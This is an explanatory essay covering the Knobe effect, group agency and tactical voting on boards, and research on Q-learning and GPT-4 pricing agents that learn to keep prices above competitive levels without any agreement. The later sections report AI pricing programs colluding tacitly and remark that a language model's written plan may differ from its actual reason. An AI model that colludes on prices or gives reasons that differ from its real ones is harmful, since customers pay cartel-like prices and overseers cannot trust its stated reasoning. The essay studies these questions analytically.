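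Differences between countries were more striking. *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures* (Robbins, Shepard and Rochat, 2017) used a similar story about an agricultural policy, in which the decision-maker was a chief executive or, in Samoa, Vanuatu and Costa Rica, the High Chief of a village. The usual pattern, in which more people call the harm intentional than the help, was clear in the United States, in South Korea and among Mexican workers on a coffee plantation. The evidence was weaker in Honduras, in Costa Rica and among Guatemalan workers on the same plantation, but these samples were very small. In Samoa the pattern reversed. The results from Vanuatu pointed the same way as Samoa's, though less strongly.

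Americans who read about a High Chief gave the usual answers, so the word "chief" doesn't explain the results in Samoa and Vanuatu, but the chief's status may. When the story was about a commoner instead, the share of Samoans who called the help intentional fell from 92% to 42%, and in Vanuatu it fell from 89% to 56%. Robbins and colleagues suggest that people in these villages hesitate to blame a chief, because blame implies punishment and punishing people is normally the chief's job. This doesn't quite fit their own results, because people there were just as likely to call the harm intentional when a chief caused it as when a commoner did. They differed only in how readily they gave a chief credit for helping.

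### Why people answer as they do

Knobe also asked people to rate, from 0 to 6, how much blame or praise the chairman or the lieutenant deserved. Blame averaged 4.8 and praise 1.4, and people who gave higher ratings were more likely to call the effect intentional. In *Intentional action in folk psychology* (2003), Knobe concludes from four experiments that judgements about good and bad play some part in our concept of intentional action.

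Some philosophers reply that people don't mean exactly what they say. "He didn't harm the environment intentionally" sounds like an excuse, so people may avoid saying it even if they think it is true. In 2021 Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood asked people whether they agreed that the chairman didn't harm the environment intentionally, but that he harmed it knowingly, was morally responsible and deserved blame. This let people condemn him without calling the harm intentional. They tended to agree, and the Knobe effect seemed to have disappeared.

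But someone might agree with such a long statement only because of its second half. Other researchers therefore gave 67 people four statements to rank, covering every combination of whether the chairman acted intentionally and whether he was responsible. About 52% ranked first the statement that he acted intentionally and was responsible, and only 21% the one that he was responsible but didn't act intentionally. In another experiment, 54 people rated a statement condemning the chairman and then one saying that he had harmed the environment intentionally. They tended to agree with the second statement even though they had already had the chance to condemn him. The effect therefore seems to persist when people are asked better questions.

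Those researchers also asked 50 people to rate all four statements. Half agreed with two seemingly contradictory ones, that the chairman was responsible and had acted intentionally, and that he was responsible and had *not* acted intentionally. Perhaps they were using "intentionally" in two senses, one that requires a motive and one that requires only knowledge. Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski had found some evidence for this in 2007. People who denied that the chairman acted intentionally tended to cite his motive, while those who said he did tended to cite what he knew.

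Moral judgement can't be the whole explanation if the same pattern appears when nothing moral is at stake. In 2008 Edouard Machery described a man who orders the largest smoothie in a shop. The cashier tells him that it now costs a dollar more, and he says he doesn't care. Most people think he pays the extra dollar intentionally. If the smoothie instead comes with a free cup that he says he doesn't care about, far fewer think he gets the cup intentionally. Machery suggests that people see the dollar as a cost the man accepts to get his drink, and the harm to the environment as a cost the chairman accepts to make a profit. But the harm isn't a cost by the chairman's own values, because w = 0, so it counts as one only if people use their own values instead of his.

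The chairman who harms the environment breaks a norm, which may lead people to think about what he should have done instead. *Contextual dependence of the Knobe effect* (Houlihan, Xiao and Phillips, 2024) tested an explanation of this kind. The study varied whether a side effect was good or bad, whether the action broke a norm, and what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. When things would otherwise have turned out well, people thought that agents who broke a norm played a larger part in causing bad side effects than good ones. When things would otherwise have turned out badly, people thought that agents who followed a norm played a larger part in causing good ones. This supports the idea that people compare what an agent did with an alternative. But participants judged what the agent caused, so the results are only indirect evidence about what people call intentional.

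Utikal and Fischbacher (2014), in *Attribution of Externalities*, propose that people judge the motive an action reveals. Suppose the chairman had said nothing about the environment. Approving the harmful programme would show that 10 − 4w is at least 0, so w, the weight he gives the environment, is at most 2.5. Anyone who cared more would have refused. Approving the helpful programme would show only that w is at least −2.5, which is true of everyone who doesn't hate the environment. So approving the harmful programme reveals a lack of concern for the environment, while approving the helpful one reveals very little about his motives.

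To avoid relying on the word "intentionally", Utikal and Fischbacher turned the story into a game for three players. The first could gain 10 points by doing something that also harmed or helped the second. The third could then move points between the other two at no cost to herself. When the first player ended up richer than the second, third players punished him for harm but hardly rewarded him for help. When he ended up poorer, they did not punish harm, and they rewarded help if it was large. The stakes were small, at a cent per point, and the transfers measure praise and blame more directly than they measure beliefs about intention.

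A new story gave a similar result, though. A small restaurant launches a burger that will harm the McDonald's next door, and its chairman doesn't care. Only 27% said he harmed McDonald's intentionally, compared with 64% for the environment story in Utikal and Fischbacher's experiment. Utikal and Fischbacher attribute the difference to his being the weaker party, but Knobe could explain it too, since few people see anything wrong with outselling McDonald's.

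Their explanation also has to account for Knobe's chairman stating his motive. We know from his remark that w is 0 in both stories, so there should be nothing left to infer. But when Utikal and Fischbacher left the remark out, 66% of people called the harm intentional and 24% called the help intentional, almost the same as before. People may not pay much attention to the remark.

### Three directors and a contradiction

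When the chairman says "Let's start the new programme", people say that the company started it. They also seem willing to attribute intentions to groups. In 2019 John Michael and András Szigeti reported a Knobe effect in stories where the agent was a group. Such talk could be just a manner of speaking, and competition can make firms look like profit-maximisers even if nobody in them is trying to maximise profit. But a company's procedures for reaching decisions can produce one that most of its directors reject.

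Suppose a board has agreed to approve a programme if, and only if, it is both profitable and safe for the river. Its three directors hold these views:

| | Is it profitable? | Is it safe? | Should we approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict the policy that all three accept. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this a discursive dilemma. If the board voted only on the two premises, profit and safety, and let the decision follow from them, the company would approve the programme. If the board voted directly on the conclusion, the company would reject the programme and still have to decide which of its two reasons for approval to give up.

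Christian List and Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. As Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, explains, they showed that when a group's questions are logically connected in this way, no voting rule can meet all four of these conditions:

- It works whatever consistent views the members hold.
- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of views.
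- It counts every member's views equally.
- It settles each question by the members' views on that question alone, and treats all questions alike.

List and Pettit would give up the last condition, as a board does when it votes only on the premises. The company may then adopt a view that most or even all of its directors reject. If the policy had three requirements, and each of the three directors thought the programme failed a different one, the board would find by two votes to one that the programme met each requirement, and the company would approve it even though every director opposed it.

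Two boards whose directors hold the same views can therefore make opposite decisions if they use different procedures. List and Pettit conclude that the directors' attitudes don't fully explain what a company does. They count something as an agent if Dennett's intentional stance is the best way to interpret its behaviour, and they think some companies, courts and political parties qualify.

The board's decision can also play the role that Bratman gives to intentions. Once the board has approved the programme, managers work out how to run it, turn down projects that would get in its way, and check each month that it is on course, even if Ben and Carol still think it was a mistake. If that is enough for an intention, the company intends to run the programme. It needn't intend to pollute the river, because nobody in the company has to plan for the pollution or make sure that it happens. Bratman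 himself wouldn't attribute an intention to the company on these grounds, since he builds shared intentions out of individual ones.

### Directors who vote tactically

Moen argues that List and Pettit overlook that directors can foresee where their votes will lead. Suppose the board votes only on the premises, and Ben cares most about stopping the programme. If everyone votes sincerely, the company will approve it. So Ben votes that it won't be profitable, although he thinks it will. Carol sincerely votes the same way, so a majority now says it won't be profitable, and the company rejects it. Carol could also have stopped the programme by voting that it was unsafe.

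If Ben and Carol care most about the decision, the company will therefore reject the programme whether the board votes on the premises or on the conclusion. Moen argues that if they care more about the company's answers on profit and safety, the company will approve the programme under either procedure. List and Pettit relied on a difference between the procedures, but the result then depends on what the directors want and is the same under both.

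Tactical votes can also give a company official beliefs that most of its directors think are false. If both Ben and Carol vote tactically on the premises, the minutes will record that the programme is neither profitable nor safe, although two of the three directors think it is profitable and two think it is safe. Anyone who treated the company as a rational agent with mostly true beliefs would find this baffling until they learned what Ben and Carol were trying to do.

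This is a good reply when, as Moen assumes, directors know how their colleagues will vote and care more about the result than about answering honestly. It is less convincing for a company in which one committee assesses profits, another assesses safety, and neither knows what the other will say. The board's procedure also still matters, since Ben had to lie about profit only because the board was voting on the premises. But we can include the procedure in a description of Ben's situation without supposing that the company has a mind of its own.

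Even if the company does act intentionally, it may not be the right thing to blame for the state of the river. *The collective fallacy* (2013) argues that a group of moral agents could act intentionally without itself being a moral agent. In that case, people angry about the river could still blame the chairman, who knew what the programme would do.

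## Pricing algorithms: collusion without an agreement

The chairman knew what his programme would do, but a company that leaves its prices to software that learns by trial and error may not know which prices the software will set, or why. If two rivals both do this and their prices end up high, customers pay much as they would under a cartel, although nobody agreed to anything and each program was designed only to raise its owner's profit.

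### How a program learns a price

Most of the research uses Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. Suppose the two ice-cream sellers on the beach each let a Q-learning program set their prices. As before, each earns £100 a day if both charge the high price and £60 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, that seller earns £130 and the other earns £30.

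Each morning, seller A's program looks up the two prices from the day before, together called the state. For each state, it keeps an estimate of what each price would earn in the long run, counting £1 tomorrow as worth 95p today. It usually charges the price with the higher estimate, but sometimes picks one at random as an experiment. These experiments become rarer over time.

At the end of the day the program revises one estimate, the one for the price it has just charged in the state it was in:

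new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (today's profit + δ × best estimate in the new state)

Here α is the learning rate, which controls how much one day's experience counts, and δ is the discount factor, 0.95 in this case. Let α be 0.15. Yesterday both sellers charged the high price, and in that state A's program estimates that the high price is worth £1,900 and the low price £1,800. Today it experiments with the low price while B stays high, and earns £130. The new state is "A low, B high", where its best estimate is £1,600. So the estimate for undercutting becomes

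0.85 × 1,800 + 0.15 × (130 + 0.95 × 1,600) = 1,530 + 247.50 = £1,777.50

Undercutting earned the largest profit possible in a day, but the program lowered its estimate of the value of this move because undercutting led to a state with poor prospects. The formula has no term for the rival, B, so the program treats B as part of its environment, like the weather.

### The forced undercut

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two such programs in a simulated market. The firms' products were similar but not identical, so the cheaper firm gained customers without taking all of them. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last round, which gave it 225 states and 3,375 estimates to learn. With typical settings, the programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle.

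By then, their profits were between 70% and 90% of the way from the competitive level, the Nash equilibrium of a single round, to the level a monopolist would earn. Prices rose by a smaller share of the distance between their competitive and monopoly levels. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt the market and got an average price of about 1.78, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.93. Calvano and colleagues found that profits were still 64% of the way to the monopoly level with three firms and 56% with four.

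High prices could mean that the programs had learned badly. Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that firms maintain by rewarding restraint and punishing undercutting, so Calvano and colleagues tested whether the programs punished undercutting. They let the programs settle, forced one to undercut for a single round, and then let both return to their learned strategies. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price by about 13% in the next round. Prices were usually back to normal after five to seven rounds. The program forced to undercut earned 3% to 4% less discounted profit than it would have otherwise, and undercutting was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs with no memory, which can't punish undercutting, made only modest extra profits.

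The ice-cream sellers could do the same with a simple rule: charge the high price if yesterday's two prices were the same, and the low price if they differed. If A undercuts, she gains £30 that day. The next day both charge the low price, which costs her £40, or £38 discounted to the day she undercut. Then both go back to the high price, leaving her £8 worse off overall.

### Punishing a price rise

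Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs, switched off the learning and repeated the forced undercut. The undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, so the original result holds up. But when they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which would benefit its rival, the rival still cut its price in 960 pairs. Epivent and Lambin had found the same response earlier. In about nine pairs out of ten, the programs' rules led back to the same prices from all 225 states, so the return to high prices after an undercut would have followed any disturbance.

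A rule that reacts to price rises can still deter undercutting. The ice-cream rule reacts to any difference between the two prices, and it still makes undercutting unprofitable. The calculation of what the best possible cheat could earn is stronger evidence against deterrence. Cheating for one round and then returning to the old rule is not the most profitable way to cheat. A program that planned its whole series of prices against its rival's fixed rule could have earned 17.5% more on average. This suggests that the high prices last mainly because the programs have stopped experimenting and so don't find the more profitable strategy.

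This seems to conflict with an earlier finding by Calvano and colleagues that, in about half their sessions, each program's rule was a best reply to the other's in the states the programs reached. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier test counted only single-step improvements. They also trained their programs for a fixed two million rounds, whereas Calvano and colleagues waited until the rules stopped changing. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs to that point, the best cheat still gained 10.4%. The discrepancy therefore remained, though five pairs is a small sample.

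They also paired the trained programs with new partners. Prices were 67% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level between programs that had trained together, but 13% of the way between programs from different pairs. When the trained programs met an opponent that would charge a high price until someone undercut it and a low price forever after, 77% of them undercut it within four rounds. A human price-fixer would presumably apply the idea of collusion in a new market, but these programs had no such idea to apply, at least until they had learned again.

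### A century of ice cream

In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel find that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's objective. If firms changed their prices every hour, 850,000 rounds would take 97 years. The simulations also assume that competitors start at the same moment with the same settings and the same menu of prices, and that they all stick to Q-learning even though the first alternative pricing rule considered outperforms it. Den Boer and his colleagues suggest that firms would probably have needed an ordinary cartel agreement to arrange all this.

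It is also unclear how many firms use Q-learning. The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that it is widely used in pricing. Werner (2025) is less sceptical in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, citing a pricing system at Alibaba that uses a form of Q-learning and a survey in which 27% of the pricing tools for sellers on sites like Amazon were claimed to be self-learning.

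In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) replaced the table of estimates with neural networks to speed up learning, using a method called soft actor-critic. When a Q-learning program updates its estimate for a price of 1.70, its estimate for 1.71 stays the same, whereas a neural network also adjusts its estimates for nearby prices. Frick's programs settled in about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years if prices are set hourly.

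Frick ran 100 simulations and tested an undercut by each of the two programs. Undercutting was unprofitable in 36% of cases, and in these the rival punished it and then gradually returned to high prices. But an unprofitable undercut isn't enough to show that a program has learned to punish, because 41% of undercuts were already unprofitable after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive. Where undercutting was profitable, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent, so a small change in profit could have reversed the result. Profits were also much lower than in the Q-learning experiments, at about 30% of the way to the monopoly level.

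Frick mentions another modern method that got more than 80% of the way there in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices no matter what its rival did.

### Threats and mistakes

Someone who sees only the prices cannot tell whether a program keeps its price high because undercutting would be punished or because it has not learned that undercutting would pay. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes how economists now distinguish "genuine" collusion, which rests on reward and punishment, from "spurious" collusion, in which the programs fail to find the profitable price cut. The two versions of seller A's program below are each shown on a morning after both sellers charged the high price.

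| | A's estimate for high | A's estimate for low | What low is really worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| B follows the rule above | £2,000 | £1,992 | £1,992 |
| B charges high whatever A does | £2,000 | £1,500 | £2,600 |

In both cases A charges high every day. In the top row, she is right to. In the bottom row, her program could make £130 every day by charging low. It tried the low price a few times early on, but B was still experimenting and happened to charge low as well, so the result was bad and the program hasn't tried it since.

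Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found what look like both kinds in a simulated financial market. Two Q-learning programs are given an asset's true value and trade on it. The more heavily they trade, the faster the price moves towards that value, and the less either can gain. Trading cautiously is therefore their equivalent of charging a high price. Other traders add noise by buying and selling at random.

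When there is little noise, a large price movement is a sign that somebody traded heavily. The programs respond by trading heavily themselves for a while before becoming cautious again, which resembles punishment. When there is a lot of noise, price movements are too weak a sign of heavy trading for that to work, but the programs still become cautious because they correct overestimates and not underestimates. If a heavy trade happens to make a big loss, the program lowers its estimate of the trade's profit and stops making such trades, so the estimate stays too low. If the trade happens to make a big profit, the program repeats it until the estimate falls to a realistic level. Profits vary most on heavy trades, so those are the trades the programs wrongly abandon, and both programs profit when both do this.

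Dou and colleagues call the two mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". They classified each simulation by how the programs reacted to a shock, a kind of evidence that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso distrust, but they also have other evidence. More noise reduced the programs' extra profits where punishment seemed to produce them and increased them where error seemed to. Giving future profits less weight also weakened collusion through punishment and had little effect on collusion through error, as one would expect, since error doesn't depend on the threat of future punishment.

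*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that high prices can also arise without threats or poor learning, because a firm that deploys an algorithm commits in advance to how it will react, and this commitment can itself push prices up.

The difference matters for intention. A program that merely shares a mistake with its rival does nothing to keep prices high, so it can't be keeping them high on purpose. Punishment is a better candidate, because a person who retaliates against a rival often does it to teach the rival a lesson. B's retaliation works as a threat, but the program doesn't retaliate in order to threaten A. On the morning after A undercuts, B's table gives a value for each price B could charge. If B charges low, as the rule requires, it earns £60 today and prices return to the high level tomorrow, which is worth £1,960 in all. If it stays high, it earns £30 and faces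 the same situation tomorrow, which is worth £1,892. B charges low because that option has the higher value, and its table holds nothing about discouraging A from undercutting again. The deterrent effect appears only in A's table, where undercutting is worth £1,992 and staying high is worth £2,000.

A follower of Dennett might say that none of this matters, and that we should call it a threat if doing so helps us predict the program. For the programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested, calling it a threat helps us predict how they respond to an undercut. But it would also lead us to expect them to welcome a price rise and to treat a new rival much like the old one, and they do neither.

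### People in the same market

Werner wanted to know whether programs collude more than people do. In his market, 60 computerised customers buy from the cheapest firm and will pay up to 4. Firms choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5 and have no costs. The competitive benchmark is 1 and the monopoly price is 4. Human participants, who couldn't communicate, played three times against different people. The table gives average prices.

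| | People, first game | People, third game | Q-learning programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | 2.14 | 2.84 | 3.97 |
| Three firms | 1.57 | 2.40 | 2.26 |

With two firms, the programs were clearly better than people at keeping prices up, but with three they lost that advantage once people had some practice. Werner selected the programs' settings for being profitable and hard to exploit, as a firm plausibly might, so the programs' results aren't typical of every Q-learning program.

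In two-firm markets, the best programs all learned essentially the ice-cream rule. They charged 4 if every firm had charged 4 or every firm had charged 1 in the last round, and otherwise they charged 1. Biologists call a version of this rule win-stay, lose-shift. When one such program faced one person, prices averaged 2.61, about the same as between two people. When it faced two people, prices averaged only 1.32, lower than the 1.86 among three people. A likely reason is that the program returns to 4 only after all three firms have charged 1 in the same round, which may seldom happen when the two people can't talk to each other.

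The people in these experiments could have told Werner what they intended. Someone who holds her price at 4 for several rounds, losing money in the hope that the other player will catch on, is trying to collude. Yet if she ran a real shop and never spoke to her rival, she probably wouldn't be breaking the law either.

### What counts as an agreement

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts look for something like a meeting of minds. It is legal for two petrol stations across the road from each other to keep their prices high only because each expects the other to match any cut. European Union law also covers "concerted practices" that fall short of an agreement, but it too lets a firm adapt to what it sees its rivals doing.

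A program that maximises profit can collude without sending messages or having an understanding with anybody. It has only a table of estimates, and its owner set it to make money, which is what every firm wants. Dou and colleagues say that this kind of collusion remains largely outside enforcement, which looks for explicit communication or evidence of shared intent. Joseph Harrington, an economist who works on cartels, reached the same conclusion about US law in 2018.

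Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, gives a journalist's version of the opposing view, that there is no collusion here to catch. He points out that to collude is to have a secret agreement, and asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. He is right about the everyday word, but Dou and colleagues use it in a technical sense, for traders who earn more than they would in competition although each could gain in the short run by deviating. That definition also covers artificial stupidity, which they admit Calvano and colleagues might not call collusion, though the choice of word doesn't affect the prices.

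In 1969 the legal scholar Richard Posner proposed that firms' conduct can supply all the shared state of mind an agreement needs. He argued that a seller who holds back from competing in effect makes an offer, which rivals accept by holding back too. If that is enough, two pricing programs could have an agreement as easily as two petrol stations could. Donald Turner had already given the main objection in 1962. He argued that a firm that considers its rivals' likely reactions is behaving as any sensible firm would, and a court can hardly order it to ignore those reactions.

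Turner's objection is weaker when a firm uses software to set prices. A court can't order a manager to stop expecting retaliation, but it can order a company to change its program. Harrington therefore suggested banning pricing programs with certain properties, which investigators could look for by testing the programs on made-up market conditions. Nobody would then have to show that a program or its owner intended anything.

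It is hard to decide which properties of pricing programs to prohibit. A ban on punishing rivals would miss programs that share a mistake and programs that always charge high prices. It might even miss Q-learning programs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the lack of any real punishment scheme counts against treating a pair of Q-learning programs as having something like an agreement. In Posner's terms, it is hard to see what either program has accepted if it would have reacted in the same way to a price rise. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest regulators could instead disrupt the pairing, for example by making firms retrain their programs, though they acknowledge that the programs may eventually learn to charge high prices again.

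According to *Artificial Collusion*, authorities have no reason yet to be very suspicious of pricing algorithms in general, except for software that carries out a cartel agreement or that somebody has coded with collusive intent. In those cases a person has the intention, and the law can deal with it in the usual way. The case is harder when an algorithm's owner makes no agreement with anyone but picks the program because she has heard that it tends to end price wars. Her extra profit depends on her rival's high price, so she intends that price as a means rather than a side effect.

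### Programs that read instructions

In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had copies of GPT-4, a language model, set prices in a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues used. None of the instructions mentioned collusion, but the models reached prices well above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Small changes in the wording of the instructions considerably changed how high prices went.

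Such a model has already been trained on a great deal of text about price wars and how to avoid them. It also writes down plans, and Fish and her co-authors found that concerns about starting a price war helped to keep prices up. A court could read such a plan, unlike a table of 3,375 numbers, and the plan would look a lot like evidence of a reason for acting. But Davidson's question about Ruth and her window applies here too, since a model could write down one reason and set its price because of something else.

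Recent cases and rules are mostly about rivals who use the same software. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that landlords gave it private information that it used to guide their competitors' rents. A settlement the department proposed in November 2025 would stop the software from using competitors' current private data to set rents. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same hotel-pricing software but were free to ignore its recommendations. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Two ice-cream sellers who had each trained their own program and never discussed it would have neither a common algorithm nor a conspiracy.
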